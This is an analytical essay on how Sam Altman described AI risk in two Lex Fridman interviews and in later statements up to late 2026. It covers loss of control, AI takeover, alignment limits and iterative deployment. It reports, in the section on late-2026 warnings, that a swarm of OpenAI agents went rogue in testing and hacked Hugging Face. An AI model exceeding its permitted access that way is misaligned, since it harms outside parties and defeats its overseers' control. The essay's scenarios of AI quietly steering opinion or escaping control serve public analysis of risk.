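# Sam Altman on AI risk in his two Lex Fridman interviews, 2023 and 2024

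## The two interviews and their setting

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 and has run it since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023. He has warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic, beginning with a blog post that predates OpenAI. In March 2023 and again in March 2024, he discussed those dangers, among many other topics, with Lex Fridman, a "computer scientist and podcaster" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). The conversations are episodes 367 and 419 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The first lasts almost two and a half hours, and the second almost two.

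The two interviews are easy to compare because so much stayed the same. Fridman hosted both, so a change of interviewer cannot explain differences in Altman's answers. Both were long, loose conversations, held almost exactly a year apart. During that year, OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back. Fridman also returned to some of his questions. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2023, he asks whether power might corrupt Altman. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from 2024, he asks whether Altman trusts himself with power. In both, he asks how OpenAI copes with competitors such as Google and what Altman would ask the first truly general AI.

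### Dates and events

In the first interview, Altman told Fridman that it was a Monday and that OpenAI had launched its new model GPT-4 the Tuesday before, so they recorded it on 20 March 2023. He also said that Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed ten days earlier, which fits that date. In the second interview, Altman mentioned that Elon Musk had just promised to release the code of Grok, a rival chatbot, "this week". Musk made that promise on 11 March 2024, so they recorded the interview in the week before Fridman published it.

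- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, its strongest model at the time.
- **20 March 2023:** Altman and Fridman record episode 367.
- **25 March 2023:** Fridman publishes it, according to the listing for Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023).
- **29 March 2023:** The press reports an open letter that asks AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
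- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman, who is back within days.
- **8 December 2023:** A new board announces that the law firm WilmerHale will review the affair, in an update to a post by OpenAI (2023).
- **29 February 2024:** Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sues the company and Altman.
- **8 March 2024:** The review ends. OpenAI declares full confidence in Altman and returns him to the board.
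- **18 March 2024:** Fridman publishes episode 419.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, dated its open letter 22 March, and DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) put the letter's publication on the 29th. Both dates were too late for the interview, so Altman's silence about the letter in episode 367 does not indicate what he thought of it. He commented on it in April, at an event that The Decoder's *Large language models* covered.

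The second interview had the opposite problem, because too much had just happened. Altman spoke with Fridman days after the review cleared him to stay and about two weeks after Musk sued, so he had legal as well as commercial reasons to choose his words carefully. He would not speak for Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI chief scientist who had taken part in the firing, or discuss an unreleased research project.

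### The terms

GPT-4 is a *large language model*, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Altman told Fridman in 2023 that after this training, such a model contains a good deal of knowledge but is hard to use. A further step, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), makes it usable. In the simplest version, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Their choices are usually used to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Altman said RLHF needs remarkably little data compared with the first stage, and that OpenAI understood the science of it less well.

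RLHF is one technique for *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The term covers modest aims, such as getting a chatbot to answer the question it was asked, and the much harder aim of ensuring that a system more intelligent than its makers still does what they intend. Many alignment researchers worry most about *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

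*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Altman does not always use it in that sense. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A *timeline* is how long it will be until AGI begins to arrive. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it is fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years. The two can vary separately, so AGI might begin to arrive next year and still take ten years to go far beyond human level.

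*Iterative deployment* is OpenAI's name for releasing successive models to the public so that people find flaws and society adapts before the systems become very powerful. In the 2024 interview, Altman used *theatrical risk* for dangers that would suit the climax of a film and therefore draw more attention than slow dangers.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

In the first interview, Altman also drew on how OpenAI was organised. The organisation began as a nonprofit but could not raise enough money as one. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Its stated reason was that it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power.

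OpenAI capped the return that investors and employees could earn at a multiple fixed in advance. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and in 2023 Altman told Fridman that the cap for new investors was "much, much lower". Almost no investment returns a hundredfold, so the cap would limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for, which was the case its founders had designed it for.

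The nonprofit's board, rather than its investors, governed the company. The company's legal duty to OpenAI's charter, a published statement of principles, came before any duty to investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The charter also allowed for a merger with another organisation that shared its values, at investors' expense if necessary, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer.

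Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor. It pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 change, and by March 2024 its investment had reached $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). In return, it had a minority economic interest but no control. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes an unusual provision that gave OpenAI's board the power to determine when the company had reached AGI.

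In 2023, Altman told Fridman that the nonprofit was "fully in charge" and could cancel the company's equity. He gave this as a reason to think OpenAI would resist commercial pressure better than its rivals, since it had no incentive "to capture unlimited value". Eight months later, the nonprofit's board used its power to fire him. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept control when the company was restructured in October 2025, but ordinary shares replaced the capped returns.

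### What the interviews can show

Both conversations are unscripted, so Altman thinks aloud, corrects himself and concedes things that a press office would probably have cut. But a striking phrase may just be the first one that came to him, so a single adjective is weak evidence of his views unless he used it elsewhere.

Fridman is a friendly host, and in 2023 he was open about why. When Altman asked him whether OpenAI should release GPT-4 for anyone to copy and modify, Fridman said no, because he knew people at OpenAI. Altman asked what that had to do with it. "Because I know they're good people," Fridman replied, but he granted that people who did not know them might well worry about so few people controlling such a powerful technology. In 2024 he told Altman that he did not think Musk's lawsuit was legally serious. Fridman is also friends with Musk, so he was hardly taking sides, but the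 remark spared Altman a harder question about the lawsuit.

Fridman does ask hard questions. In 2023 he had Altman respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, and in 2024 his question about whether Altman trusts himself with power drew one of Altman's frankest answers. But Fridman seldom follows up. The clearest case is in episode 419, where he asks whether Altman is afraid of losing control of AGI itself. Altman says that this is not his top worry, and they leave the subject after a few more exchanges, 87 seconds in all. They then spend more than three and a half minutes on Fridman's next question, which is why Altman writes his tweets without capital letters.

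The board crisis, by contrast, fills most of the first 24 minutes. About 18 minutes in, Altman says they have spent "the last 20 minutes" on one dramatic weekend, when OpenAI is really about "the other seven years". Safety also comes up elsewhere, in connection with arms races, the theft of models and the way OpenAI organises its safety work, so the episode spends more than 87 seconds on it. Fridman chose most of the topics, and if Altman spoke less about extinction in 2024 than in 2023, that is partly because Fridman asked him less about it. A direct answer, such as the one about his top worry, is much better evidence of his views than the share of time spent on a subject.

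### The transcripts

Fridman's website carries a transcript of episode 419, with a notice that people made it and that it may contain errors. In one error, Altman recalls two board members telephoning the morning after the firing to say "We don't want to store a lot of value here", where he must have said "destroy". In another, when he sets out the possible combinations of timeline and takeoff, the transcript pairs "slow timelines" with "long timelines" and "a short takeoff" with "a fast takeoff", which are near-synonyms where he needed opposites. The 2023 interview has the correct version of the same scheme, so his meaning is clear.

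The opening minute of episode 419 is more likely to mislead because it is a montage of later excerpts. In it, Altman says that "the road to AGI should be a giant power struggle" and that he expects this to be the case. In the full conversation, he retracts "should" between those two sentences: "Well, not should." The montage omits the retraction, so quoting from it makes his prediction look like a recommendation.

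The transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast *#419* uses timestamps from the video, while the outline on the episode's page uses timestamps from the audio, which run nearly seven minutes later. The board discussion, for example, starts at 1:05 in the transcript and at 7:51 in the outline.

The transcript for episode 367 comes from a third party, The Singju Post, and is rougher. Its best-known error is in a passage about competition. Altman says that nobody wants to destroy the world, and the transcript continues, "we've got the mollusk problem". He must have said "Moloch", the name of a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander popularised the name for situations in which competition pushes everyone towards a result that none of them wants. A standard example is an AI company that cuts corners on safety because its rivals will too. Read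 that way, the passage is one of Altman's plainest acknowledgements of the danger of a race.

Elsewhere the transcript attributes a long answer by Altman to Fridman. The answer compares the contest over the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to the old race for faster processors. The speaker must be Altman, because he goes on to describe how "we" work at OpenAI. Futurism and The Decoder both reported him making the same comparison in April 2023. Just before that answer, Altman appears to state that GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters, but he was repeating an internet rumour, which Fridman then traced to a slide from one of his own talks.

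Some errors in the transcript affect the argument about safety. In the transcript, Altman says OpenAI tests its models in public because the world's collective intelligence "will be OpenAI and all of the red teamers we can hire" (red teamers are testers who try to make a model misbehave). The sentence only makes sense with "will beat". Another sentence is harder to correct. Altman is listing the benefits of nonprofit control, and one of them, as printed, is that it "protects us from making decisions that are not in any like shareholders' interest". Read literally, this means the nonprofit protects shareholders' interests, the reverse of what the 2019 terms provided. The slip may be Altman's or the transcriber's, and only the recording can settle which.

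## How dangerous Altman said AI could be

Altman's remarks about danger address how bad the worst outcome could be, how likely it is, where it ranks among his worries, and how much public attention it should get. Someone can consistently rate a danger high on one of these questions and low on another. A pilot may agree that a mid-air fire would kill everyone on board, yet think it very unlikely, worry more about fog on most days, and complain that passengers talk only about fires. Much of the apparent contradiction between Altman's two interviews comes from mistaking his answer to one of these questions for his answer to another.

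### The worst outcome and its likelihood

In the 2023 interview, Fridman raised Yudkowsky's argument that AI will kill everyone because keeping a superintelligent system aligned is close to impossible. Altman replied that "there's some chance of that", according to The Singju Post's transcript, but didn't estimate how likely it was. He said people had to acknowledge the possibility, or they would put too little effort into preventing it. Later he said that he and Musk, who was attacking OpenAI on Twitter at the time, agreed on "the magnitude of the downside of AGI".

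Fridman also asked Altman to make the best case for Yudkowsky's position. Altman instead referred listeners to one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, which he called well reasoned although he disagreed with much of it. He objected that many predictions had turned out wrong, both about what AI would be able to do and about which safety problems would be hard. He concluded that people should learn early from real systems and limit the number of situations they must get right the first time.

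This reply is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky argues that building a superintelligence is a situation of that kind, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. A poor record of prediction is also a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts as well as gloomy ones.

In 2024 Fridman did not ask Altman how likely an AI catastrophe was, and Altman did not retract any of his earlier statements when they discussed loss of control. He called the problem "super hard" and agreed that it could still surprise him. The only probability he gave in connection with theatrical risk was "not zero", for the chance that somebody would eventually shoot him. The interviews therefore do not provide two figures that would show whether his estimate of the risk of extinction fell.

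### What worried him more

Altman told Fridman in 2023 that he was "a little bit afraid", that it would be crazy not to be, and that he sympathised with people who were a lot more afraid. But when Fridman asked whether he would recognise when a system became superintelligent, Altman changed the subject to his "current worries", which were disinformation, economic shocks or something else on a scale nobody had prepared for. He said none of these required a superintelligence or a machine "waking up and trying to deceive us".

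Altman said nobody would know if language models were steering most of the conversation on Twitter. On the economy, he pointed to the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where social media and banking apps had helped depositors withdraw their money at a speed not seen in 2008. He called that a very small preview of what AGI would bring. He was relaxed about work looking quite different in the future, but nervous about how fast the change would come and how slowly institutions might adapt.

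Even before that, in a public interview with the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, Altman said that he was more worried, in the short term, about accidental misuse. In the same answer he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", which people still quote as his bleakest phrase.

When Altman told Fridman in 2024 that loss of control was "not my top worry", he had ranked other worries above it for at least a year. He also said that he had worried about it more at times in the past, and that it might become his top worry again. He did not say that he had stopped worrying, though his answer is often read that way. His remark about the past suggests that his worry had declined somewhat, but he did not say when he had worried more, and 2015 would fit better than 2023.

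Altman did not say what his top worry was, and Fridman did not ask. Elsewhere in the episode, Altman said he was nervous about an arms race between AI companies and that state actors were trying to break into OpenAI. If those had become his top worries, he had only reordered the nearer dangers and still ranked loss of control below them.

### The theatrical-risk argument

In 2023 Altman said that nearer dangers got too little attention, and that much of the founding work on AI safety predated large language models and had not been updated to account for them. In 2024 he added that many "very smart, I think very well-meaning AI safety researchers" had become "super-hung up" on loss of control without making much progress, and that this focus had pushed other serious risks out of the discussion.

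In a conversation about nuclear power, Fridman asked whether mass hysteria explained why the building of reactors had stalled. Altman agreed, and said he worried about the same thing happening to AI. He said air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have, yet most people would worry more about living next to a reactor than next to a coal plant. He attributed this to "the way we're wired", which leads people to give more weight to dangers that would suit a film than to slow ones. He returned to this idea half an hour later, when Fridman asked about an AI escaping "the box" and connecting to the internet, which Altman called "a theatrical risk".

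Altman's account of how people react is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much attention loss of control deserves, because we can't judge from a danger's vividness how likely it is or how many people it would kill. The comparison between nuclear power and coal works because both industries have decades of recorded deaths, so anyone can check the fear against the harm. No such record exists for AI systems that escape human control, so Altman could not show that people overrate this danger, as they do with reactors, rather than underrate it.

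The analogy also fails on scale, because a society can learn from even the worst reactor accident, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Reactors have a good safety record partly because engineers took meltdowns very seriously, so a low death toll does not show that the worry was wasted. A lack of progress is not an argument for moving on, either. Altman said in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to align a very powerful system, which sounds like a reason for more work.

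Altman anticipated some of this criticism when he told Fridman that loss of control still needed work, that OpenAI had "great people" on it, and that he was happy other researchers kept at it. His remaining claim, about how much public discussion each risk gets, is reasonable in principle, because a debate only about extinction would neglect fraud and unemployment. But he gave no evidence that those problems had been neglected.

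In May 2023, ten months before the second interview, Altman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement does not strictly contradict what Altman said in 2024, because AI could cause extinction without escaping human control, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. Still, by signing it he helped draw attention to the most dramatic outcome, and he later complained that a dramatic outcome was getting too much attention.

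### From the 2015 post to the spring of 2026

Altman's most pessimistic published writing on AI risk is a blog post from 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but was unlikely to kill everyone, whereas a superhuman machine could. Without being evil, the machine might use up what people need to live while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He accepted that such a machine could solve many of humanity's problems, but did not think that was the default outcome. He also criticised people who acknowledged the danger but dismissed it as distant.

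Altman has never retracted what he said about how severe the danger could be, but his tone has varied, and it was mildest in the summer of 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, he wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that "we are about to find out" how far intelligence could go beyond the human level. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince readers all would be fine, when by default it would not be.

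Within weeks he sounded different, saying on a podcast that "No one knows what happens next", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. Platformer also describes a podcast from that year in which he compared work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking what they had done.

In October 2025 Altman described a danger that had not come up in this form in either Fridman interview. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that most people who think about AI safety fall into two camps, one that fears bad people using AI and one that fears a misaligned AI taking over on purpose. Altman found it "much scarier and more interesting" that models could "accidentally take over the world". In his scenario, much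 of the world talks to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations, and it might slowly persuade everyone of something, though nobody intended it and the model had no plan. Cowen, a professor, said that in his experience people are pretty hard to persuade, and Altman replied, "I hope you're right."

Altman's concern that one model could quietly persuade the world of its opinions grew out of what he had said about Twitter in 2023, and it undermines the theatrical-risk argument. People in such a world would have lost control in a broad sense, since they would no longer be deciding its direction. Yet Altman said this was less theatrical than "chatbot psychosis", in which a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. By his own account, then, one of the scariest ways of losing control was an untheatrical risk, like coal plants. "Theatrical" could still describe a deliberate takeover, but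 no longer loss of control as a whole.

According to a criminal complaint reported by Platformer, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026 and then threatened to kill everyone inside OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote the same day that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found the appeal hollow because Altman had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, which could be expected to frighten people who believed him. That is a fair criticism of Altman's part in raising public fear, but it does not show that he now thought AI less dangerous, because a person with any view of AI could call for calm after an arson attack.

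### The warnings of late 2026

By July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Altman was saying he supported pacing the technology's advance, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. He gave his reasons on 2 September at a G20 summit in North Carolina, where Allen interviewed him (*Axios interview*, 2026). Before the interview, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

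Altman wanted to base his case for caution on more than that one incident. He said progress was very rapid and the models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said. He expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. In the same interview, he said he did not want to go "too doomer" and that everything had gone better so far than people had expected.

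Less than two weeks later his ranking had changed. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post on X in which he named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of it, or a single person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He said avoiding both meant taking a "narrow middle path", since a small group that keeps tight control of AI to make it safe may end up controlling everyone else. Loss of control, which had not been his top worry in 2024, was now one of his top two, a change he had told Fridman might happen.

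In early November, in Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, Altman warned against surrendering decisions to advanced systems. On 18 November he spoke to the New York Times. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports him saying that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed on this but differed about the risks and safeguards.

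This fits poorly with what he had told Cowen a year earlier on Conversations with Tyler, that he would be ashamed if another big company put an AI in charge before OpenAI did. When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman said he meant the whole thing, and asked how OpenAI could speed that up. One company run by an AI is far from a world run by one, and people could presumably still overrule it. But if AI chief executives make better decisions, competitors will want them too, and control could pass to AI gradually through appointments that each make sense.

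OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman also signed, went further than anything Altman had told Fridman about the danger. It argues that people's control of the future is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two men want AI laboratories to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

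In 2023 Altman wanted alignment to improve faster than capability, a condition that set no limit on how capable AI could eventually become. The new proposal sets a limit, which he would raise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people themselves become more capable. The post also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Even so, his position had changed since *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he was content to find out how far beyond human intelligence AI could go. Eighteen months later he wanted the permitted level of capability to depend on safeguards.

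### Why his emphasis moved

Altman says his view changed because the evidence did, which explains the timing well. His 2024 answer was explicitly about how he saw things "currently". By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond a test and attacked an outside company, which is close to what Fridman had asked about. The calmer years in between also make sense if, as Altman says, things had gone better than expected. His explanation fits 2015 less well, because he had the least evidence then and was the most alarmed. Perhaps he was alarmed because he knew so little, since he thought then that progress might look slow and suddenly become very fast.

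Another explanation is that he fits his message to his audience. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter fasterplease, read the 2025 essay as a well-timed answer to public anxiety and to warnings of mass unemployment from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. That would explain why he could be soothing in an essay and fearful on a podcast within weeks. It explains less well why he gave much the same warning to reporters, on X and on OpenAI's website in the autumn of 2026. But public opinion had changed too. Platformer cites a survey from that spring in which most voters thought AI was advancing too fast, so following his audience would also have led him to give that warning.

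One reason to think commercial interest shaped Altman's statements is that he wrote his darkest warning before he had an AI company to protect. Platformer adds that OpenAI has lobbied against several attempts to regulate it, even as Altman spoke of existential danger. But commercial interest can explain whatever he says, because calm statements reassure customers and legislators and alarming ones advertise the product. In the September interview, he promised "much, much, much more capable models" just before OpenAI released one. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he insists that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, but a chief executive would say that whether or not commercial interest was the motive.

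Altman's proposed remedy, a limit that every laboratory accepts, is more informative than his tone. It suits OpenAI's interests, because the company would lose much less ground to its rivals than if it adopted a limit alone. The proposal could still be sincere, since a company that feared both a catastrophe and its competitors would ask for the same thing. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed. He wrote of Altman's concern, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," and noted that the post appeared hours after Amodei had announced a delay to Anthropic's next model.

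## What AGI is, when it will come and how to make it safe

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. That commitment means little unless someone can tell how close AGI is, and Altman has since changed his standard for AGI several times.

### A moving definition

The essay defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". A month later, Altman asked Fridman whether GPT-4 was an AGI, then said it was "definitely not". According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said specific definitions were starting to matter, but he didn't offer one. He joked that a science-fiction novel with GPT-4 as its AGI would be a bad book. He was more exact about superintelligence, saying he would not call a system superintelligent if it could not add significantly to scientific knowledge.

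In 2024 Altman told Fridman that the question of when AGI will come is "very poorly formed", because people mean such different things by the word. He preferred to ask when systems would be able to do particular things. But he also gave two tests for AGI. The first is that it should bring a major transition in the world, though not a "singularity". He asked whether the global economy felt any different since GPT-4, and Fridman said no. The second, which Altman called personally important, is that AGI should significantly speed up scientific discovery.

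In 2023, Altman had used discovery as his test for superintelligence. Applying that test to AGI in 2024 made the standard harder to meet, since a system could do most office work as well as people and still discover nothing. Yet by then he expected less of the first AGI. In 2023 he looked forward to asking an AGI to explain all of physics, but in 2024 he doubted that the first one could answer whether a complete theory of physics exists.

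He loosened his definition of AGI again in May 2025. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written statement to a Senate committee, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, but he was confident that it would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a stricter standard, which required a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks and generates at least $100 billion in profit.

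By September 2026 Brockman had welcomed the public to "the AGI era". Altman told Fortune that he accepted a definition of AGI much like the one in the contract, but without the part about profit. He also said that arguing over whether AI had met the definition could distract people from how capable the models were.

He has a point, because gradual progress has no obvious moment when a model becomes AGI, and a model that can break into computers is dangerous whatever anyone calls it. But OpenAI had made promises that depended on the term. If the same model counts as AGI to Brockman but not under a contract, nobody can say when the extra caution is due. Rules based on particular capabilities, such as those Altman preferred to discuss in 2024, would avoid that problem.

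### Short timeline, slow takeoff

Altman has been more consistent about how he would like AGI to arrive. In both interviews he described a grid of when takeoff begins and how long AI then takes to get far beyond human level. In 2023 he suggested that takeoff might begin the following year or in 20 years, and might last one year or ten.

| | Slow takeoff (10 years) | Fast takeoff (1 year) |
|---|---|---|
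| **Short timeline (begins in 1 year)** | 11 years: Altman's preference | 2 years |
| **Long timeline (begins in 20 years)** | 30 years | 21 years |

In 2023 Altman called a short timeline with a slow takeoff "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI made its decisions with that world in mind. In 2024 he called it "the safest quadrant". A slow takeoff gives people time to notice problems and fix them. His preference for a short timeline is harder to understand, because a long timeline with a slow takeoff would leave 30 years to prepare instead of 11. In 2023 he said he preferred it because a slow takeoff is harder to get if AGI starts late. So he can accept that the 30-year world would be safer and still think it is unlikely, which makes his 2023 wording more accurate than his 2024 wording.

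He didn't tell Fridman why a late start should make takeoff faster. The February essay explains why, in a passage that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes in full. It argues that an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", meaning available computing power that AI developers are not yet using. One commenter explained that if researchers stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, the AGI someone finally built might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop. Its owner could run a huge number of copies at once. If AGI instead arrives when it needs nearly all the hardware there is, it can expand only as fast as people build chips, data centres and power stations.

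Another commenter noted that this is an argument against pausing research, which is only one way to get a long timeline. AGI might also take 20 years because it is hard to build, and if laboratories used every chip they could buy during that time, little computing power would be left over. The commenter added that AI companies in 2023 could still use much more computing power, so an AGI that arrived very soon would have had room to expand quickly.

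In 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* took this to mean that he thought superintelligence was within reach. If he was right, the timeline is short, and whether the world gets the future he wanted depends on how fast takeoff is.

### The case for iterative deployment

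Altman's preference for that future is also the basis of his case for releasing models early and often. The case has four premises:

1. AGI is safer if it arrives gradually than if it arrives suddenly.
2. Starting early makes a gradual arrival more likely.
3. Public release reveals problems that internal tests miss.
4. Lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

Altman told Fridman in 2023 that it would be "really scary" to release nothing for years and then drop a very powerful AGI on the world all at once. The February essay adds that a gradual transition lets people try the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. His critics mostly agree that a gradual arrival is better, but they doubt that OpenAI's releases make it gradual.

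One reason for doubt is that a release also shows rivals what is possible and encourages them to hurry. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race between AI companies, shortening timelines and making it harder for them to coordinate. Another replied that OpenAI had postponed GPT-4 partly to avoid such acceleration. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had finished the model the previous summer and then spent months testing and aligning it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, so delaying GPT-4 did not undo ChatGPT's effect on the race.

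Altman himself gave another reason in 2024. He said progress felt "pretty continuous" to him, but Fridman said that from outside it still came in leaps. Altman replied that OpenAI's goal was the opposite of "shock updates to the world", so it must be "missing the mark", and perhaps it should release GPT-5 differently. This is a large concession, because iterative deployment is meant to help the public adapt. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might be very different from earlier ones.

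The February essay also predicted that the final stages of the transition would go "pretty quickly" even if it started slowly, because AGI might speed up its own development. OpenAI is now working towards AI that can speed up AI development. In *Built for broad benefit*, from 2026, the company says that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. It argues that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, and it wants the world to be able to slow development when necessary. Without that ability, automated research could cause the fast takeoff that Altman said he was "very afraid" of.

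The premise about starting early conflicts with Altman's business plans. If unused computing power makes takeoff dangerous, it seems strange to want far more of it. In 2024 he told Fridman that computing power might become "the most precious commodity in the world" and that the world should invest heavily in making more. He denied saying he was raising $7 trillion for this, but in 2025 he told the Senate about Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure. A LessWrong commenter concluded that the overhang argument was probably a rationalisation for what Altman wanted to do anyway.

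Using new chips straight away prevents an overhang only if their owners can't or won't switch them to more dangerous work. Altman expected people to use them straight away, since cheap computing power would let an AI read his email all day as well as try to cure cancer. But a data centre used for reading email could soon be running thousands of AI researchers instead.

The premise about public release has better evidence. Altman said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 internally and with outside red teamers, but the public found strengths and weaknesses that OpenAI could never have found alone. He said he was not proud of the bias in the first version of ChatGPT, but that many of its critics thought GPT-4 was much better. OpenAI can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, which limits the damage from a bad release.

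Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that this approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and exposed people to harmful behaviour before OpenAI had fully dealt with it. Whether he is right depends on how much harm a mistake can do. In 2023 Altman wanted OpenAI to make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". That is a good reason to release a biased chatbot, but not a system that could help start an epidemic. Altman told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. It suggested that the stakes were no longer low even when OpenAI was only testing its systems.

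The February essay said that OpenAI would significantly alter its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but did not say how anyone would know when that had happened. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil as usual while promising to do an amazing job on climate change later. Even if the company is sincere, its interests may lead it to wait for conclusive proof of danger that never comes.

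Altman conceded most on the premise that lessons carry over. He admitted to Fridman in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to align a very powerful system. RLHF worked at the current scale, he said, but perhaps it wasn't even mostly an alignment technique, because it also made models more useful. There is good reason to doubt it will keep working, because human raters may be unable to judge the plans of a system that understands far more than they do.

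In its February essay, OpenAI replies that AI can help people evaluate and monitor more complex models, and can later suggest new alignment techniques. It also says its best safety work has come from its most capable models. One LessWrong commenter asked which work that was, and another thought Altman was not taking seriously the possibility that alignment is much harder than an engineering problem. Others answered that the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky describes is implausible and that Altman was entitled to plan for more likely cases.

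The main question is whether dangerous behaviour appears first in a mild form or only in systems capable enough to hide it. If it appears first in a mild form, people can study it in weak models and prepare for strong ones. Otherwise, years of experience with chatbots could make people confident without making them safe. The four premises don't establish which is true. They support the release of weak models more than the release of strong ones, because the risk grows as models get stronger and the earlier lessons may stop applying.

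### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which caused an argument about the company's history. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, it released only a partial version because it feared misuse. It released the full version months later. In the 2025 post, OpenAI attributed this caution to an outdated belief that AGI would come in a single leap. On that view, the only way to practise for the leap was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

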